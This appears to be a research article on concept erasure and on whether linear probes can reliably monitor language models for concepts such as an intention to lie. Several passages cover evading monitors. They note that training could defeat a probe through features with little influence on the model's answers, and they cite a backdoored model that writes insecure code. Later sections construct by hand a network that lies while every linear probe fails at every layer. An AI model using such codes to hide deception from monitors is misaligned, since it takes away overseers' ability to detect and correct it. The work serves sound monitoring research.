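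In a small example from the paper, both coordinates of an activation contain the answer y, so the activation is (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves (0, y). A later layer that reads the first coordinate then fails, while one that reads the second is unaffected. We can't tell from either outcome whether the network could work without y, because the edit left y in the second coordinate. On nesting depth, the networks lost close to a third of their accuracy after the edit, while new probes did as well as before.

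In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), researchers tested 25 prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B failed to give the true answer. Removing the direction of a linear probe for falsehood across a band of layers never restored the true answer and changed the output on only 3 prompts, no more than removing the direction of an unrelated word. Removing the direction of the false answer's own token restored the true answer on 11. The researchers concluded that being able to decode a concept doesn't imply control over what the model writes. That is fair for this direction, but the edit may have left most of the information about falsehood in place.

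A similar result concerns memorised text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe to tell passages that a small language model, Pythia-70M, had memorised from paraphrases that it hadn't. After they removed the probe's direction at one layer, the probe's advantage over a baseline fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages almost as well as before. The baseline measured how easily the probe could tell two paraphrases apart. The edit removed most of the signal at that layer, but not all of it, and the other layers were not edited.

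### Removing the whole subspace

Jiang then ran INLP until no new probe beat chance, or until it had found 100 directions, and removed all of those directions from the running network at once. Jiang made this edit at the first layer where the answer was about as readable as at any layer. For parity and permutations, that was usually the last layer.

To compare tasks, Jiang reported the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost:

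relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A drop of 0 means that the network was unaffected, and a drop of 1 means that it was reduced to guessing.

Removing all the linear information reversed the conclusion drawn from removing single directions. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task for parity and permutations, the networks lost 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%, so these networks relied on the directions that linear probes found.

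It's less clear that the networks lost all linear information about the answer. In only three of the ten combinations of network and task, probe accuracy fell to chance in every run before the limit of 100 erased directions. The clearest cases are the two with Mamba-2, the newer version of Mamba. On parity, a new probe scored 51.7% after the erasure (chance is 50%), and the network lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy. On permutations, the probe scored 18.4% (chance is 16.7%), and the network lost 98%.

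By contrast, after INLP had removed 100 of the parity LSTM's 128 dimensions, new probes still averaged 86% accuracy, but the network had lost 96% of its above-chance accuracy. A lot of linear information remained that the network's fixed output step couldn't use. So a large drop in accuracy shows that a trained network relied on particular directions, but not that it could never have learned to work without them.

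The results for nesting depth are harder to interpret, for the same reason as those for dependency labels in BERT. INLP reached the limit of 100 directions in every run, and removing 100 random directions already reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 31 to 64%. Jiang therefore also compared the networks after removing 32 directions. The transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy, against 4% for random directions, and the two versions of Mamba lost 56 and 67%, against 3 and 1%. Removing random directions did more damage to the LSTM and the GRU, so the evidence for them is weaker.

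Jiang repeated the test on two larger networks, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the same kind of task. On parity, removing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions reduced their above-chance accuracy by 71% and 89%, respectively, while removing random directions reduced it by 2% and 1%. Removing a single probe direction had reduced Mamba-130M's accuracy by only 0.02%. The larger networks store the answer more redundantly, and erasure reached chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across parity and nesting depth, so complete erasure might have reduced accuracy further.

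### The run that lost nothing

The small Mamba network on parity was the exception among the ten combinations. Its four runs lost 46% on average, but with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. In one run, removing only 23 directions with INLP reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, yet the network still solved the task as well as before.

The argument from erasure depends on cases like this one, in which the network must be using parity. This was also the only run in the study where complete erasure did not impair the network's performance. Jiang doesn't treat the result as a special property of Mamba, because results varied widely between runs elsewhere too.

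It's also strange to find such a case here, because the edit applied to the last of the four layers and left little computation between the edited activation and the answer. The activation may still have contained a linear rule that logistic regression didn't find, which can happen when some examples are extreme outliers. Or the output step may have been able to use a nonlinear trace. Jiang doesn't report how well a nonlinear monitor, or a linear probe trained for accuracy, could read parity from that run after the edit. Either result would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

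### A model told to lie

None of the concepts so far is an intention. In the closest experiment, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They started from an existing linear probe for whether a statement is true.

They used a sparse autoencoder instead of erasing the concept. This separate network approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes to each affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

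Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Much of what this probe read therefore had little influence on the model's answers, but a smaller part had a lot.

The edits didn't make the model honest either. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True", and the model's accuracy didn't improve. Tiwari and colleagues removed at most a few dozen features in most of these comparisons, so truth may well have remained linearly readable. We can't tell from this experiment what the model would do if all linear information about truth, or about the instruction to lie, were gone.

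### Where behaviour barely changes

The table lists the main experiments that erased a whole concept rather than one direction. The control column gives the result of removing the same number of random directions.

| Concept and network | Layers erased | Linear probe after erasure | Behaviour | Random control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase starts, BERT (INLP) | Last | About 59%, the majority rate | Word prediction 94.00% → 94.21% | 93.75% | Elazar and colleagues |
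| Coarse part of speech, BERT (INLP) | Last | About 32%, the majority rate | Word prediction 94.12% → 61.92% | 89.65% | Elazar and colleagues |
| Coarse part of speech, BERT (LEACE) | Last | 25.87%; majority rate 31.76% | Word prediction 94.12% → 90.18% | 93.95% | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues |
| Dependency labels, BERT (LEACE) | Last | 14.33%; majority rate 11.44% | Word prediction 94.12% → 86.82% | 93.71% | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues |
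| Part of speech, LLaMA 7B | Every layer | Linearly guarded on the fitting data | Error 0.69 → 1.73 bits per byte | 0.69 | *LEACE* |
| Gender in biographies, BERT | Last | Chance | Profession accuracy 79.3% → 77.3% | None | *LEACE* |
| Speaker's gender, Wav2Vec2 | Every layer | Near chance | Word error rate 2.76% → 2.77% | None | Krishnan and colleagues |
| Speaker's gender, HuBERT | Every layer | Near chance | Word error rate 2.07% → 2.90% | None | Krishnan and colleagues |
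| Permutations, Mamba-2 | Last | 18.4%; chance 16.7% | Loses 98% of above-chance accuracy | Loses 2% | Jiang |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | Last | 51.7%; chance 50% | Loses 97% of above-chance accuracy | Loses 0% | Jiang |
| Parity, one run of Mamba | Last | 51.4%; chance 50% | Loses nothing | Loses 0% | Jiang |

Erasing the linear information barely changes behaviour for phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, for a speaker's gender in Wav2Vec2, and for gender in the biographies when measured by overall accuracy. A network can do most of each of those tasks without the concept. Behaviour changes more for part of speech, dependency labels and permutations, though in BERT the size of the effect depends heavily on the erasure method. Among concepts that a network has to use, erasure barely changes behaviour only for parity, in a single run of a four-layer network.

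## What does unchanged behaviour after erasure prove?

In one parity run, a network solved its task as well as before even though linear probes could no longer find the answer in its last layer. The network may have been using a nonlinear code. But behaviour can survive erasure for at least six other reasons:

- The network never used the concept.
- It used the concept only in layers before the edit.
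- Later layers rebuilt the concept from other tokens or from correlated features.
- The edit removed the concept from the data used to calculate it, but not from new data.
- The label named a different concept from the one the network uses.
- The measure of behaviour was too coarse to show the change.

These explanations have different consequences for someone monitoring a model. If a probe reads an unused by-product of the network's processing, training could remove that signal without hurting the model's performance, and the probe would stop working. If later layers rebuild the concept, a probe one layer later can still find it. If the concept is encoded nonlinearly, it can escape every linear probe only if it stays in that form through all the layers.

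### Did the edit remove the right information?

An experimenter can easily check whether an edit fails on new data by fitting a new linear probe to edited activations that weren't used to calculate the edit, then testing the probe on further examples. If the probe does better than chance, linear information about the concept remains, and the network may be using it.

In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) required this check before drawing any conclusion. They studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. They used LEACE to erase nine physical properties or groups of properties, and accepted an erasure only if a probe tested on new jets scored at most 0.02 above chance. Four of the nine erasures failed. After they erased a jet's mass, for example, a probe still placed 9.9% of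 jets in the correct one of 20 mass ranges, compared with about 5% by chance. A failure like this doesn't threaten a monitor, because the monitor can still use whatever information the erasure missed.

A wrong label is harder to notice, because the probe for that label does fail after erasure. An experimenter might erase whether a statement is true while the network's behaviour depends on whether the user told it to lie. To test for this, the experimenter can relabel the edited activations with each other candidate concept and fit new linear probes. If one of these probes succeeds, the monitor can stay linear but needs better labels.

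Even with the right label, an edit can leave information that only shows up in context, as in the chest X-rays from which He and colleagues erased the chest-tube concept. They had in mind a hospital that shares activations so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients had a chest tube. After the erasure, the activations passed two common checks:

1. A linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to calculate the edit, as LEACE guarantees.
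2. On new images, the best classifier reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 that someone could reach by knowing only the diagnosis. The activations therefore seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

The AUROC of 0.886 reflects how often chest tubes and collapsed lungs occur together. About 88% of images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of about ½ + (0.88 − 0.11)/2 = 0.885.

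But when He and colleagues compared only images with the same diagnosis, a classifier that also received the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. The overall figure didn't show this because only about a fifth of the pairs used to calculate it share a diagnosis.

Much of this leakage was nonlinear, since logistic regression reached only 0.606, and some of the linear part came from sampling error. When the researchers calculated the edit from the same images they tested, logistic regression reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. A version of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis lowered these figures to 0.502 and 0.483, so ordinary LEACE had left a small linear trace that sampling error doesn't explain.

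A language model often has context that a probe fitted to all the data together lacks, such as the topic of the conversation, and its later layers can combine that context with whatever information the edit left. He et al. give an extreme example in which an activation records only whether two random bits differ. No classifier can learn either bit from the activation alone, but anyone who knows one bit can work out the other. To look for this leakage, an experimenter can fit a separate probe for each context or give one probe the context as an extra input. If a linear probe then succeeds, a monitor can use the same method.

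### Could the experiment have detected a change?

Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered BERT's overall accuracy by only 4 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues broke down the effect by type of word and found that accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners, such as "the", and 60 points on conjunctions, such as "and", but rose by about one point on nouns.

They also used a finer measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities the model gives to every possible word before and after the edit. It is zero if no probability changes, and it can rise even if the most likely word stays the same. For coarse part of speech, it was 0.19 after LEACE and 0.00 after removing random directions.

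Averaging over layers can hide an effect too. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that used LEACE to erase negation from BERT, one layer at a time, and measured how well BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another. Erasure seemed to help slightly on average across the deeper layers, but at layer 6 it cut accuracy from 59% to 45.7%.

For a rare intention, an experimenter should therefore measure behaviour on the inputs where the intention ought to matter, and compare the model's probabilities as well as its final answers. It also helps to know the smallest change the experiment could have detected, which *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports with every null result. If a finer measure reveals a change, the model was relying on the linear information, and there is more reason to trust a probe that reads it.

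Neeraj and Sarkar added two controls that would make a null result more convincing. They erased the correct answer itself, which should ruin the network's performance if the experiment works. Accuracy fell from 74.6% to 9.4%, close to the 10% expected by chance. They also erased a jet's angle around the beam, which shouldn't matter because rotating the whole jet leaves the network's inputs unchanged. At the last layer, this did no more damage than random edits. At an earlier layer, it lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, more than any of 999 random edits, although a linear probe couldn't detect the angle there. The researchers couldn't explain this and drew no conclusions from erasures at that layer.

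Neeraj and Sarkar also found a problem with the usual random control. Only 22 of the 128 coordinates in the network's final normalisation step have any appreciable weight, so a direction chosen uniformly at random lies mostly in coordinates the network barely uses. Comparing a concept with such directions can make the concept look more important than it is. To avoid this, they chose random directions along which the activations vary. The flawed control can't explain a null result, but it may have exaggerated some contrasts between erasure and random removal in other experiments.

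### Signals the network doesn't use

Linear probes can read many things that have little effect on what a model does. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that a linear probe on Google's Gemma could tell, on new prompts, whether a gain or loss had been realised or existed only on paper. Steering along that direction didn't reliably change the model's choices about risk. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes on Qwen3 14B could often identify the broader category a concept belongs to, but the directions they used only weakly influenced the model's word predictions. The same method found directions with much more influence in two Llama models.

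Steering along one direction can't show that a concept is unused, because the network may use it in another form. A better test is to change the concept in the input while keeping everything else the same. If the output doesn't change, the network doesn't use the concept for that task. This is hard for an intention, because an experimenter can change the instructions but can't set the intention directly. Still, if the network never uses a concept, that concept isn't an intention, even if a probe can decode it accurately.

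A probe can combine signals the model uses with signals it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that could tell true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, even when Gemma had instructions to lie. Removing sparse-autoencoder features that aligned with the probe but had little influence on the model's answers changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing features that ranked high on both alignment and influence.

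The size of the edit doesn't explain why the two groups affected the answers so differently. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed about half as many answers as removing 16 features that ranked highly on both counts, even though the first group accounted for more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%).

Much of the probe's signal did affect the model's answers, even though many of the features that lined up with it did not. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, while removing random features changed under 1%. The researchers also chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, taking into account how strongly each was active. Removing these changed 17.6% of answers.

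This mixture would matter if developers trained the model against the probe. Training could lower the probe's score by changing the less influential features, with little effect on the model's answers. A probe that relied only on the influential features would be harder to evade, because changing them would also change what the model does.

A behaviour can also disappear while its signal remains. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trained models so that a classifier reading their activations would be worse at telling evaluation from deployment. Some of these models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code when triggered. The training suppressed the insecure code but didn't fully remove the information about whether the model was being evaluated or deployed. A probe for that information could keep raising alarms after the dangerous behaviour had gone.

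Conversely, a direction can have a strong influence but be a poor predictor of a label. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B where intervening had a very large effect. The direction distinguished two kinds of reasoning task with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. A probe that read the whole activation was right every time, so the activation did contain the information.

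Some networks use a concept early on and leave a readable trace of it in later layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) investigated this in image models that count objects, using patching, which copies activations from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that covered the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count well from those tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

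Patching replaces everything in a token, so the middle-layer result may not reflect a nonlinear code for the count. The tokens may have carried only the information that a later layer added up to get the count, such as whether an object was present.

An experimenter can test whether a network uses a concept only in its early layers by repeating the erasure or patching at each layer and seeing where the effect on behaviour disappears. A monitor should then read the layers before that point. A probe on later layers might work just as well on the current model, but it would rely on information that the model no longer uses and could lose without any change in its behaviour.

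### Concepts that come back

Zhang and colleagues give a clear example of a concept that returns after erasure. They studied how the model AION-1 helps to predict a galaxy's redshift from brightness measurements and an image. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxy's light, and it indicates the galaxy's distance.

The predictions depended on how spread out the galaxy looked. Replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness reduced the share of variation in redshift that the predictions explained (R²) from 0.931 to 0.556. Blurring the image, which makes the galaxy look larger, reduced it to 0.766. Both figures are lower than the 0.869 from a predictor trained on the brightness measurements alone. The compact blob harmed predictions most for the most spread-out galaxies, and blurring harmed them most for the most compact ones.

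They then used LEACE to erase this property after the first of the model's 12 blocks. The R² of a linear probe for the property fell from 0.903 to about 0. After the attention step of the next block, a new probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. By the end of the model, the figures were 0.913 in the edited model and 0.936 in the unedited one.

The erasure still made redshift harder to recover with a linear probe at the end of the model. The probe's R² was 0.865, compared with 0.918 without the edit and 0.908 after a control edit calculated from shuffled labels. The property that returned therefore did not fully replace what the edit had removed.

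The erased information may have returned without any nonlinear code. The researchers calculated the edit from the average of each galaxy's 585 token activations, so LEACE's guarantee covered only that average. Suppose that, after the edit, one token has the value +1 for large galaxies and −1 for small ones, and another token has the opposite values. Their average is zero for every galaxy. But if attention in the next layer gives the first token more weight, the size becomes readable again. A linear probe on that token would have found the size even at the edited layer. Zhang and colleagues note that their results don't show whether the model recomputed the erased information or formed it in a different way.

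They also found that removing a single component can be just as misleading. Attention has several heads, which move information between tokens in parallel. One head in the first block carried the most linear information about how spread out the galaxy was, with an R² of 0.767. The network clearly used this property, but switching off that head changed the R² of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002, even among the most spread-out galaxies. The network didn't need that head because the other 11 together carried as much information about the property, with an R² of 0.771.

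An experimenter can test for rebuilding by leaving the edit in place and fitting new probes after every later layer. If the concept returns, they can erase it at every layer. If this has a large effect when erasing it at one layer had only a small one, that suggests the network was relying on what it had rebuilt. Calculating a separate edit for each token position would help show whether the information came from other tokens. In all these cases, someone monitoring the model doesn't need a nonlinear monitor, because they can read a few more layers instead.

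### What would single out a nonlinear code

Ruling out the other explanations makes a nonlinear code the likely answer, but a direct test is more convincing. An experimenter would first show that a nonlinear monitor, such as a small neural network, can detect the concept in the edited activations while linear probes, including ones trained for accuracy, fail on new data. Because the monitor can also detect information that the model doesn't use, the experimenter would then have to remove the nonlinear trace and show that behaviour changes more than it does after an equally large control edit.

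*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) offers a method for the second step, LEOPARD, which projects activations onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the classes have similar distributions and not just equal means. It removed almost all information about gender from GloVe word vectors. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder to recover. But removing many dimensions can also damage a network in ways unrelated to the concept, so the control has to remove the same number.

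Neeraj and Sarkar's results show why accuracy that remains after erasure is hard to interpret on its own. They erased 108 known properties of jets together, and the network's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 41.3%, still well above the 10% expected by chance. Its ability to recognise jets from some particles, such as W and Z bosons, fell no more than under random edits. These jets tend to have masses close to a particular value, so the network may be able to recognise them just from whether the mass falls within a narrow range. Erasing linear information about mass may leave this nonlinear information in place, because jets outside the range can be either lighter or heavier. The researchers mention this explanation but say their results don't test it, because recognition rates for each type of jet also change when the network shifts its predictions from one type to another.

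Evidence that a network uses a nonlinear code at one layer doesn't show that it could evade linear probes at every layer. Concept scrubbing doesn't settle this either, because the network may rebuild the linear form of the concept between edits, as the early layers of Wav2Vec2 did with gender. In ordinary use, nothing would remove the rebuilt form, so a linear probe could read it.

An experimenter therefore has to fit a probe to each layer's output before the next edit changes it. If those probes also fail at every token position, and the network's behaviour still depends on the concept, the network has encoded the concept nonlinearly at every layer. None of the erasure experiments described so far, including the parity run, meets this standard.

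## Can a network act on information that no linear probe can read?

We can use a few examples, small enough to check by hand, to determine mathematically whether a network could keep a concept nonlinear at every layer and still use it.

### Two signs and their product

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the concept is their product. The product is +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so by the equal-means theorem from *LEACE*, no linear probe does better than a constant guess under any convex loss.

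Every linear probe also has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Flipping both signs keeps each point in its class but reverses the order of the scores, so a probe must rank the classes wrongly as often as correctly.

A well-placed threshold can still do better than chance. The rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 picks out only the point (1, 1). Used to detect a product of +1, it classifies three of the four points correctly, catching half the positive cases with no false alarms. Logistic regression would miss this rule, as it did in the earlier example with outliers, but a probe trained to maximize accuracy could find it.

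No code can rule out such thresholds completely. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that a distribution is fully determined by its projections onto all directions. Two classes with different distributions must therefore differ along some direction, and some threshold on that direction flags a larger share of one class than of the other. A code could defeat every threshold only by giving the classes identical distributions, and then nonlinear monitors would fail too.

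But the advantage can be tiny. If the concept is the product of 100 random signs instead of two, no linear threshold is right more than 54% of the time.

A network can read the product of two signs easily. A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Four of them are enough:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
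- h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| Activation | Product | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The sum h₁ + h₂ equals |x₁ + x₂|, and h₃ + h₄ equals |x₁ − x₂|. Therefore:

h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ = |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| = 2x₁x₂

The left-hand side is a weighted sum, so a linear probe on the four units reads the product perfectly, although no linear probe could read it before this one layer.

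The calculation also works if the coordinates vary in size, as real activations do. It then gives twice the smaller of the two absolute values, with the sign of the product. The product of 100 signs is no harder in principle, because it depends only on how many of the signs are negative, and one layer of 100 ReLU units can compute it from their sum.

### One direction, two features

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* contains a similar code in a trained network. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a small classifier to recognise eight features of a short text, such as whether it is a question or mentions a food. Seven of the features are linear at one layer. Entrants had to find the eighth and explain how the network represents it.

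The feature was whether the text mentions a country. One entrant's linear probe for it had an AUROC of 0.487, while a small neural network reached 0.987. The classifier stores this feature along almost the same direction as food. Let z be an activation's position along that direction. z is positive when the text mentions a food and negative when it doesn't. z is close to zero when the text mentions a country and far from zero, on either side, when it doesn't. The square of z alone predicted the country label with an AUROC of 0.976.

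Suppose z is +1 or −1 for texts that mention a country and +2 or −2 for texts that don't. Both groups average zero, so no linear probe on z can fully separate them. But |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so the next layer can separate them with only two units.

The classifier also uses this code. Another entrant found a plane in which texts that mention a country lie near the centre, then moved activations within it. Moving them inwards flipped 82% of the classifier's answers for texts that don't mention a country, and moving them outwards flipped 99% for texts that do. The answers about the other seven features changed only about 1% of the time.

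The feature was hidden from linear probes at only one layer. In one entrant's tests, the probes identified it with 99% accuracy one layer earlier, 43% at that layer and 96% one layer later. BlueDot doesn't explain how it trained the classifier, so we can't tell from this case whether ordinary training would produce such an encoding. But the case does show a trained network using a feature that standard linear probes at one layer miss.

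### Does a concept have to become linear before it affects the output?

In both examples, the next layer makes the concept linear again. Earlier work on erasure, including *Null It Out* and *Amnesic Probing*, relied on the argument that a classifier or language model can't use a concept that isn't linear, because its last step computes a linear score for each possible output. If that were true, every network would have to make a concept linear before it could affect the output, and a monitor could always find the concept by reading enough layers.

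Ravfogel and colleagues showed in *Log-linear Guardedness* that the reasoning holds under certain conditions when a classifier has two possible outputs, but fails when it has more. They studied a log-linear classifier, which computes a linear score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The classifier predicts something other than the erased concept, such as a person's profession from activations with gender erased. A second classifier then tries to guess the person's gender from only the label the first one chose. If it succeeds, the erased concept has leaked into the output.

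Their theorem for two labels concerns a concept with two values, such as gender in their data. It requires a stricter kind of guardedness than equal means, one that holds against probes that give one fixed probability on one side of a threshold and another on the other, such as 0.8 and 0.2. If no such probe gains more than a small amount of information about the concept, the label can't reveal more than that amount either.

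With two labels, the label shows only which side of a threshold the activation is on. A thresholded probe on the activation could therefore make the same guesses that the second classifier makes from the label. The theorem assumes that all such probes fail, so the second classifier must fail too.

This theorem requires more than equal class means. The rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 is a classifier with two labels, and whenever it chooses the first label, the product of the signs must be +1. Its output therefore reveals information about the concept even though the two classes have the same mean.

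Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a version for accuracy. Suppose both values of the concept are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the concept with accuracy above 50% plus ε. Then the share of examples that get a particular label differs by at most 2ε between the concept's two values.

When a classifier has more than two labels, its output can reveal the concept completely. Their example has a cluster of activations in each quadrant of a plane, and opposite quadrants belong to the same class, as with the two signs. A classifier with four labels gives them the weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), with α positive. At the point (1, 1), the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the softmax gives the first label a probability of 99.5%, and at each of the other three points the matching label gets the same probability. The most probable label therefore identifies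 the quadrant, which determines the product of the signs.

The assumption that the output has only two values fails here. With two labels, the activations that get a given label all lie on one side of a line. With four, the border between any two labels is still a straight line, but the first and third labels together cover two opposite quadrants, which no single line can separate from the other two quadrants. Each label's score is linear in the activation, so the nonlinearity comes from picking the highest score.

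The two theorems also define guardedness differently, but that doesn't explain their different conclusions. For the product of 100 signs, even the best threshold barely beats chance, so the activations nearly meet the stricter condition too. A softmax with 101 labels, one for each possible number of negative signs, can still reveal the product perfectly.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's activations for short biographies after erasing linear information about gender. When a classifier chose between two professions, its choices revealed very little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers to assign labels that revealed gender as fully as possible. With four to eight labels available, the classifiers' choices revealed gender almost completely. An ordinary profession classifier isn't trained to reveal gender, so it may leak much less.

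### What the last layer of a language model has to reveal

A language model's last step works like one of these classifiers with tens of thousands of labels, one for each token. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, write the probability of a token as proportional to exp(x·g), where x is the last activation and g is a vector that the model has learned for that token. For two tokens A and B, the softmax's total cancels out:

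log(P(A)/P(B)) = x·(g_A − g_B)

The right-hand side is the score of a linear probe with weights g_A − g_B, and it is positive exactly when A is more likely than B. A linear probe at the last layer can therefore always identify which of two given tokens the model gives the higher probability. Anyone with access to the model's weights can construct this probe without labelled data, and training the model against probes cannot make it fail.

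Marconato and colleagues studied models that assign identical probabilities to every next token after every text. They set aside the parts of the last layer's activation that don't affect any probability. What remains in one model is an invertible linear transformation of what remains in any other. If a linear property depends only on what remains, either all such models have it or none do, so replacing one with another can't hide that property at the last layer.

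One example is whether a text is in English. Suppose a linear probe on a model's activation at the end of the text predicts how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. Under the theorem's conditions, such a probe exists for every model with the same output probabilities. This property therefore can't become nonlinear at the model's last layer unless some of the model's predictions change.

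The result covers only the last layer, so models with the same outputs can differ in their earlier layers. It also requires exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models only approximate. And it doesn't rule out that all of these models represent lying nonlinearly.

The guarantee about two tokens is of limited use for monitoring a model, because a model can begin a lie with many different words, and the odds of one set of words against another are generally not linear in the activation. If the first and third labels in the four-quadrant example begin false answers and the other two begin true ones, no linear probe can predict whether the model is about to lie with a lower convex loss than a constant guess, even at the last layer.

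The guarantee also applies only just before the model writes a token, when a probe that reads its preference reveals little more than the token itself. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could predict tool calls before the model had written any of its reasoning, but the last step doesn't guarantee that a decision will be linearly readable so early.

A model's preference for "yes" has to be linear at the last layer, but that preference alone doesn't show whether the model intends to lie, because whether "yes" is a lie also depends on the true answer.

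### A lie that never becomes linear

This gap makes it possible to design a network that lies without ever representing the lie linearly. Let t be +1 if the true answer to a question is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Let a and b be two other signs that the network picks up from the prompt. All three are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The network should tell the truth when ab = +1 and lie when ab = −1. It works in four steps:

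1. The activation starts as (t, a, b).
2. The first block computes p = ta with four ReLU units and adds p as a new coordinate.
3. The second block computes y = pb in the same way and adds y.
4. The network answers "yes" if y = +1 and "no" if y = −1.

Since y = tab, the answer is false exactly when ab = −1.

Every coordinate has the same mean whether the network is lying or not. For example, y equals t when the network is honest and −t when it lies, and t is positive half the time, so y averages zero in both cases. t, a, b and p also average zero in both cases.

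The ReLU units inside the blocks don't reveal the lie to a linear probe either. The first four depend only on t and a, and all four combinations of t and a are equally common in honest and lying runs. The other four depend on p and b, whose combinations are also equally common in both. Even a linear probe that reads all the coordinates and units at once can't get a lower convex loss than a constant guess.

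The order of the multiplications matters because computing ab first would have given the network a coordinate that directly shows whether it is about to lie. The network instead multiplies a by the true answer first, which gives the same result without computing ab.

The threshold rule a − b > 1 still catches half of the lies and flags no honest answers. A deeper network can remove most of this advantage by making the lie depend on the product of 100 signs instead of two. Each block multiplies one more sign into the running product, starting with t, and erases the coordinates it has just used.

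A linear threshold at the first layer can then flag lies at a rate at most 8 percentage points above its rate for honest answers. After the first block, the true answer no longer has its own coordinate, and no single layer contains any information about whether the network is lying. Every linear probe at every layer has an AUROC of 0.5. A nonlinear monitor could still detect lies perfectly at the first layer by multiplying the 100 signs.

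The combined state of the signs meets the working definition of an intention to lie, even though each sign means something else on its own, because that state precedes the lie and drives it. Flipping any one of the 100 signs turns an honest answer into a lie. Each sign is linearly readable, so a monitor that knew which signs mattered could catch the network by reading them with linear probes and multiplying the results. The multiplication would make the monitor nonlinear.

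Whether a linear probe can detect the lies also depends on the data. In the version with two signs, suppose the true answer is "yes" 90% of the time. The network then answers "no" in 90% of its lies but only 10% of its honest answers, so a linear probe that reads the answer detects lying with an AUROC of 0.9. Splitting the data also helps the probe, because among prompts where a = +1, the network lies exactly when b = −1, and a linear probe on b is always right.

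So each of the three versions of the claim, from weakest to strongest, is true of some network. With two signs, every linear probe fails at one layer, as measured by convex loss or AUROC, and in the network with 100 signs, every linear probe fails at every layer. That network processes a single token position, so a probe can't find the lie at another position. The exception is the choice between two given tokens, which is always linearly readable at the last layer. However, these networks have weights chosen by hand, and their existence doesn't make it likely that training would produce anything similar.

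## Does training lead networks to nonlinear codes?

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If no sequence of such steps leads to a network whose lies are undetectable by linear probes, the hand-built examples pose little practical threat. Belrose and colleagues left open whether linear erasure would lead networks to learn a nonlinear code during training. Researchers have since studied this question by erasing linear information either from the training data or from the activations during training.

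### Learning from images whose class means are equal

Quirke and Belrose applied LEACE to the pixels of small labelled images, so that every class had the same average image. Their datasets included CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, such as ships and frogs. They then trained several kinds of network from scratch on the edited images, in which a person can still easily recognise a ship.

The networks still learned to classify the images, so gradient descent can find and use information that has no linear form. But at every width and depth tested, they learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss than on the original images.

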